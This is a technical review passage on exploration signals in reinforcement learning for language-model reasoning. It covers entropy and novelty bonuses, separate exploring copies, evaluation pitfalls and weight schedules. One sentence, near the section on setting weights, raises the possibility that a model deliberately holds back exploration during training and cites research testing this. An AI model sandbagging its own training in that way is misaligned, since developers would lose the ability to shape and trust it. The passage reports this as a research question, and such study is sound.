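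The forgetting step targets tokens to which the copy gave high probability p. It raises log(1 − p), which pushes a token's logit down in proportion to p, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the push of one with a probability of 0.1. Lowering log p instead would give less likely tokens a larger push, proportional to 1 − p. The step runs only when average entropy has fallen below 0.3, so it doesn't affect a policy that is still exploring.

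| Model | GRPO | Best tuned alternative | EEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.6 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 35.9 | 38.3 |

The alternatives to EEPO were a higher temperature, a larger entropy bonus, clip-higher and more rollouts. The entropy bonus was the strongest alternative for every model. EEPO took about as long to train as GRPO. Roughly two thirds of its gain over GRPO came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

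EEPO also has to correct for the difference between the two policies. If a token has a probability of 0.02 in the original policy and 0.05 in the copy, the ratio in the GRPO objective starts at 0.4, so the token counts for less than half as much as it normally would. The copy finds unusual responses more often, but each one has a smaller effect. In ExpDis, by contrast, fine-tuning gives every selected solution its full weight.

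*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) changes the model's internal activations during sampling. It clusters past rollouts and computes the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect rollouts in each cluster. It then adds these differences to the activations as vectors, using different vectors for different rollouts of the same problem. The verified results update both the policy and the vectors.

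### A separate sampling head

*R2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small extra network, called a "rollout head", to the policy during training. The head adds a correction to the score of each possible next token, and developers discard it after training. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the head learns while the rest of the model stays fixed. In the second, the head stays fixed and generates rollouts, and the main policy learns from them with an ordinary reward for correctness and format.

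The head's own reward favours rare outcomes. Each rollout receives 1 divided by the number of rollouts in its group with the same task reward. If seven of eight are correct, each success receives 1/7 and the single failure receives 1, before normalisation. The head therefore learns to fail sometimes on easy problems and succeed sometimes on hard ones, so the main policy can learn from groups with mixed results. Training the main policy on this reward would teach it to make mistakes.

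Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42.2 under GRPO to 45.6 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 54.4 to 57.2 for one with 8 billion. On GSM8K, the school mathematics set, the larger model did no better than with GRPO. The ablations on the smaller model suggest that the reward for rare outcomes was not the main reason for the gains:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.74 |
| Alternating stages without the head | 82.18 |
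| Head with reward for rare outcomes | 83.17 |
| Head with ordinary reward | 83.55 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the separation itself matters most. But freezing parts of the model in turn, without a head, produced more than half of the improvement. The last two rows differ by about five problems, too few to show that either reward is better.

### Separate prompts for exploring

The separation that needs the fewest resources uses the same parameters with different prompts. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) does this with a method called ICE. In each group of eight rollouts, five receive a different strategy instruction, such as looking for a symmetry that simplifies the problem, and three receive only the problem. DAPO trains the model on all eight. A second term in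 the objective raises the probability of the correct rollouts when the model sees the problem without an instruction, which is how people will use it.

For Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens, average accuracy rose from 24.4 with DAPO to 25.6 with ICE, a relative gain of 5.0%. Over five training runs, the 95% interval for the gain was 0.6 to 1.6 points. As with ExpDis, filtering was essential. In a single run without the correctness filter, accuracy was 12.9% lower than with DAPO.

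The gain did not extend to Qwen3-4B, where accuracy was 4.5% lower than with DAPO, although the interval included zero. Even before training, adding the instructions raised the smaller base model's pass@256 from 51.2 to 54.4 but lowered the larger one's from 63.3 to 55.8. Dilkes and colleagues suggest comparing pass@k with and without the instructions as a low-compute test before training. Two models are too few to establish how well this test predicts success.

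ICE also did not stop the smaller model from narrowing. After training with ICE, the model's pass@256 was 47.5, compared with 48.3 for DAPO and 51.2 for the base model. When the ICE-trained model received the strategy instructions again, its pass@256 recovered to 50.8. The model could still produce many of the other solutions, but it no longer did so with the plain prompt.

### Dividing a search for research ideas

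Exploration and exploitation can also run side by side without any training. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ways to improve two training programs. An automated system wrote the code for each idea, ran it and measured the result. After an initial batch of new ideas, each batch had two parts. For exploitation, the models received earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and were told to propose variants that combined their strengths. For exploration, they received a random selection of earlier ideas and were told to propose something completely different. The split was even at first and gradually shifted towards exploitation.

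Within ten batches, the search raised the accuracy of a small mathematics model from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other task, it cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search continued, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet reached 69.4% in the third batch, after finding that a simple policy-gradient method without clipping beat GRPO on this task and then tuning that method's settings.

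With GPT-5 on the second task, the search beat the same number of independently sampled ideas. This shows that the results of earlier experiments helped, but not how much the even split or the later shift contributed. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis that includes the same search, Yang (2026) cautions that the best ideas at this small scale may not work on larger models or other data.

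Si and colleagues also trained an idea-generating model with GRPO, using the experimental results as rewards. On the first task, the average result rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best result in each batch did not improve. On the second, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 at the end. The trained model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, was weaker than the models used for the search, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two approaches. Still, training narrowed the model's ideas, as RLVR often does in mathematics, on a task where finding one excellent idea matters more than producing many safe ones.

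## How a signal is chosen, tested and scheduled

Whether a bonus acts on the final model or on a temporary copy, a developer has to decide what it should reward, how strongly and for how long. No experiment has ranked the four families of signals across many tasks, so the choice depends mostly on what the developer can measure and the resources available.

### Matching the signal to the task

The choice of signal depends most on whether the developer has an accurate checker. If so, they can start with a verified-outcome signal, which needs no new measurement, and give any other bonus only to correct rollouts. Otherwise, any bonus has to stay small enough that it can't outweigh an imperfect judgement of quality.

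When a task ends in a short answer, counting answers measures novelty with little computation. Agents often produce a long series of actions instead. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) therefore could not compare its method for agents with Song and colleagues' answer counts, and compared it with random network distillation and Cheng and colleagues' entropy term instead. An agent that can run tests or ask questions can also use information gain, if the developer can measure the agent's beliefs.

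GPU memory sometimes limits which signals a team can use. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, describes dropping the KL penalty because the policy and the reference model did not fit together in the memory of two H100 GPUs. A team with that limit also can't use a novelty bonus that needs a second copy of the language model, but it can use token entropy, which needs only the probabilities that the policy already computes.

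How much harm a bad bonus can do depends on what the model is for. If the model only has to find the best packing of circles, it doesn't matter whether it loses the ability to translate. That loss would matter in a general assistant, so the developer has more reason to apply the bonus only to a temporary copy of the model, as Exploration-Distillation does.

| Family | What it needs | Extra cost | Typical failure | Signal that offsets it |
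|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | next-token probabilities, or several predictors that can disagree | almost none for entropy, more for disagreement | rewards varied mistakes and unusual wording | verified outcomes, as in effective entropy |
| Novelty | a record of other attempts and a way to compare them | small for answer counts, larger for hidden states | rewards gibberish or rewording | verified outcomes for gibberish, a strategy classifier for rewording |
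| Information gain | a belief about an unknown and actions that test it | high if the agent must predict many possible results | favours useless facts and trusts overconfident beliefs | task reward |
| Verified outcomes | an accurate checker and at least one success | little beyond the ordinary reward | gives no guidance on unsolved problems and amplifies false successes | novelty for unsolved problems, a second independent check for false successes |

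### Comparing signals under one method

Results from different papers can't show which signal is best, because the models, baselines and amount of tuning differ. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, compared random noise, surprisal and entropy within a single method. They kept the KL penalty but multiplied the reference model's probability for each response by a factor q, which they call a guide. The policy that maximises the new objective is

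π*(y) = q(y) × π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

This amounts to keeping the ordinary KL penalty and adding a bonus of β log q(y). The factor for a response is the product of the factors for its tokens:

- The random guide draws most factors from a normal distribution centred on 1.
- The surprisal guide gives larger factors, on average, to less likely tokens.
- The entropy guide uses 1 + 0.3 × (H − 1.2) where the entropy H exceeds 1.2, and 1 elsewhere.

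The entropy guide gives a position with an entropy of 2.2 a factor of 1.3. A response with ten such positions has a combined factor of about 13.8, which adds 0.13 to its reward at the β of 0.05 that Lee and colleagues used.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 1,000 steps with each guide. The table shows averages over three sets of competition and other hard problems. The forward KL penalty in the fourth row averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, so it penalises the policy for dropping any of them.

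| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8 | 70.1 |
| GRPO with a forward KL penalty | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| GRPO with random guide | 26.7 | 72.2 |
| GRPO with surprisal guide | 25.2 | 71.8 |
| GRPO with entropy guide | 28.4 | 72.9 |

Entropy ranks first, but its lead over random noise is fragile. The pass@1 scores match whole numbers of correct answers if each model answered the 234 problems once per seed, with five seeds. If so, the model trained with the entropy guide got 328 of 1,170 answers right, compared with 325 for random noise, 313 for plain GRPO and 299 for surprisal. The average favours entropy because it gives the 40 AMC 2023 problems, where entropy scored highest, the same weight as the 134 MATH-500 problems, where noise scored highest.

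Lee and colleagues also chose the entropy guide's two settings by their scores on AMC 2023, one of the three test sets. Six of the nine combinations they tried scored below plain GRPO's 43.0 pass@1 on that set. The other two guides followed schedules that rise and fall over the run, while the entropy guide stayed fixed, so the guides differed in schedule as well as signal. The comparison gives some evidence against surprisal but does not show that entropy works better than noise.

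The entropy guide also can't favour a rare token over a common one at the same position. Entropy belongs to a position, so every token that the policy could write there gets the same factor. The guide favours responses that pass through uncertain positions. Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with a rare correct response whose first token has an entropy of 5.0, and a common response to the same prompt whose first token has an entropy of 0.1. By their own definition, the two values must be equal, because both tokens directly follow the same prompt.

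Adding the entropy guide to DAPO raised average pass@256 from 69.6 to 71.2. But the DAPO baseline had no KL penalty, and the guide works through one. The ordinary penalty alone made a difference of 1.3 points in the GRPO runs, so adding a penalty may explain most of this gain too. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 57.2 to 47.7, and the guide recovered only 0.6 points. The guided model performed better than the GRPO model on logic puzzles unlike its training data.

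*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) compared a diversity bonus with clip-higher, an entropy method and pass@k training. Over three runs, its bonus had the highest average at every k from 2 to 32. As in *SAGE*, the winning method was the researchers' own, which they had the most reason to tune well.

### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k can rise without a model exploring more widely. A policy that knows one way to solve a problem and succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@32 of 27.5%. If training makes it more careful and its success rate rises to 5%, its pass@32 rises to 80.6%, although it has tried no new method. Conversely, a policy that learns a second method without becoming more accurate keeps the same pass@k. *SPS* (2026) therefore calls pass@k an indirect proxy for exploration and also measures how similar a model's responses are to one another.

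The choice of k also matters. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because, with many more attempts, flawed reasoning can reach the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 32 random guesses include the right one 3% of the time, and 256 guesses do so 23% of the time. However, stopping at 32 would miss some of the losses described earlier, which appeared only at k = 200 or above. Large values of k are safer for tasks such as formal proofs, where a guess almost never passes the checker.

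A list of solved problems gives more detail than an average score. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) records which problems remain unsolved after k attempts. Comparing these records from before and after training shows whether the model solves the same problems more reliably or has gained some and lost others.

Every attempt at an unsolved problem is wrong, so the way to tell whether the policy is still trying different things is to measure how varied its wrong answers are. Chen and colleagues did this on maze tasks in their study of pass@k training, and also tracked policy entropy. When they rewarded pass@k, entropy began to rise around step 200. Both measures also rise when a policy produces nonsense, so interpreting them requires reading the responses.

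### Distinct wording and distinct strategies

Different measures of variety can disagree about the same models. Punjwani and Goldblum applied several to the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME 2024 problems:

| Measure | DAPO | ExpDis, one round | ExpDis, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.251 | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Strategy groups per response | 0.096 | 0.120 | 0.143 |
| Distinct final answers per problem | 8.5 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
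| Share of four-word sequences that are distinct | 0.308 | 0.357 | 0.339 |

The full method produced higher entropy and more strategy groups than a single round, but fewer distinct answers and distinct word sequences. The students' wording became less varied over successive rounds as their accuracy improved, and Punjwani and Goldblum conclude that varied wording is not a useful target.

Measures that divide by the number of responses also depend on how many responses the evaluator draws. If a model uses six strategies, the ratio is 0.375 with 16 responses and 0.094 with 64. Such scores are comparable only between samples of equal size.

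Strategy groups come closest to what exploration should increase, but a classifier has to identify them. The simplest classifiers match key phrases. Lee and colleagues counted a proof by contradiction when a correct solution contained a phrase such as "leads to a contradiction". By this count, the frequency of proofs by contradiction was 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% with the entropy guide. This method misses proofs by contradiction that use other words, and it counts solutions that mention a contradiction without using one.

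Restricting the count to correct solutions doesn't ensure sound reasoning either. In one example from *SAGE*, the GRPO model gave 6 instead of 8 as the median of 5, 7, 9 and 9, but still reached the right final answer.

Punjwani and Goldblum instead grouped solutions with Li and colleagues' classifier, which compares two solutions at a time. Small errors add up because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of solutions. Eight solutions form 28 pairs. If all eight use the same strategy and the classifier has an independent 95% chance of being right about each pair, it makes at least one mistake in 76% of cases. Depending on the grouping rule, one mistake can split a strategy into two groups or put two strategies in the same group.

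A developer can estimate a classifier's errors by asking people to label a sample of pairs. A policy trained on the classifier's reward may have learned to exploit those errors, so the developer should evaluate the policy with a different classifier.

### Side effects, chance and computation

The verifier's reward can rise while the model gets worse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, removing the KL penalty raised the training reward substantially but lowered test scores. A fair test therefore needs new problems from the training domain and tasks from outside it. Punjwani and Goldblum's general tests do not cover translation, long conversations or the refusal of harmful requests, so a model could pass them and still have become worse at something its users need.

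Repeated training runs show how much of the difference between two methods is due to chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is larger than many of the gains in this field. Averaging five runs per method reduces this to 1.3 points. Sampling more answers from one trained model measures only the variation in that model's answers, so it can't replace repeated training. Lee and colleagues report five seeds, but their settings list only one training seed, so their error ranges may leave out the variation between runs.

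Methods trained for the same number of updates can use different amounts of computation. In Punjwani and Goldblum's comparison, 300 updates used 19,200 rollouts, but that count excludes the rollouts that DAPO samples and discards, and the supervised fine-tuning in ExpDis. Methods that make responses longer also use more computation per rollout. It is fairer to compare methods by total tokens generated and total hardware time.

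Using any of these signals assumes that the model does not deliberately hold back its exploration. Researchers have begun to test this assumption, for example in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

### Setting the weight and its schedule

The effect of a bonus weight depends on the scale of the signal it multiplies. When Punjwani and Goldblum compared three novelty measures, they gave all three a weight of 0.5, roughly the best value for random network distillation. A prediction error, a distance between vectors and an elliptical bonus have different typical sizes, so the same weight can encourage exploration strongly with one and weakly with another. Random network distillation did best on all five benchmarks, but the weight had been tuned only for that measure.

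Standardising the signal removes the difference in scale. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on tasks without an exact checker, offers two optional bonuses, one for diversity in the hidden states and one for usefulness. It subtracts each signal's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by 0.1. A response one standard deviation above the mean for diversity therefore earns an extra 0.1.

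If the method standardises bonuses within each group, though, the most unusual response still gets about as large a bonus as before, even when the policy's responses have become almost identical. Bonuses based on raw counts or prediction errors do shrink as attempts become familiar, even if their weight is fixed.

Developers can also lower the weight itself during training, reasoning that a policy has most to discover early and should later consolidate what it has found. The perplexity bonus in *CDE* improved accuracy only with a falling weight. In ExpDis, a schedule of four falling weights beat a constant weight of 0.5, but the four averaged 0.46, so the test slightly changed the total pressure to explore as well as its timing. Running the same four weights in reverse order would show whether the timing matters.

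A third option is to adjust the weight during training to keep a measured quantity near a target, as the entropy-control methods described earlier do. The developer then does not have to guess how quickly the policy will narrow. But the choice of measure matters more, because the weight keeps rising until the measure reaches its target. If the measure is the share of distinct word sequences, the policy can reach the target just by rewording its solutions.

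Lee and colleagues' results for nine combinations show how hard it is to tune on a small benchmark. Pass@1 ranged from 37.5 to 45.0 with no clear pattern, and no combination was best at both pass@1 and pass@256. Tuning on separate problems would keep a lucky setting from inflating the final result, though it would not remove this noise.

### What large training runs use

Technical reports on open models from 2026 describe much simpler methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained a separate specialist model for each domain using GRPO, with settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models. It then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. The models that explore are therefore separate from the final model, though the purpose of this design is to combine skills from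 several domains.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit (clip-higher) and no KL penalty, and notes that recent large open training systems have converged on leaving the penalty out. *Aryabhata 2* also raised the upper clipping limit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a 552-billion-parameter model, reports no new training algorithms and credits essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable sets of tasks. None of these training algorithms, as described, includes an explicit novelty bonus.

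Exploration in these runs comes from sampling, looser clipping and the choice of tasks. Yang and colleagues count task choice as a form of exploration in their survey. In the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash pipeline for coding tasks, several agents attempt each new task, another agent inspects the attempts, and a repair agent adjusts requirements that are too easy or too hard. This keeps tasks within reach of ordinary sampling. The developers held the optimisation method fixed while they improved the tasks, so their result shows that better tasks help, but not whether a better exploration signal would also have helped.

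In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes reinforcement learning for the most advanced models as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, and says the learning signal comes mainly from data. He cites a recent open run for a model called Beam, which used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts.

Scale helps less with any single hard task than you might expect from these numbers. If a run spread 100 million rollouts evenly over a million tasks, each task would get 100. Among tasks that the policy solves once in 10,000 attempts, it would then solve only about 1%. The run can still make progress because the policy can learn from many easier tasks, and some of what it learns may make it more likely to solve the harder ones.
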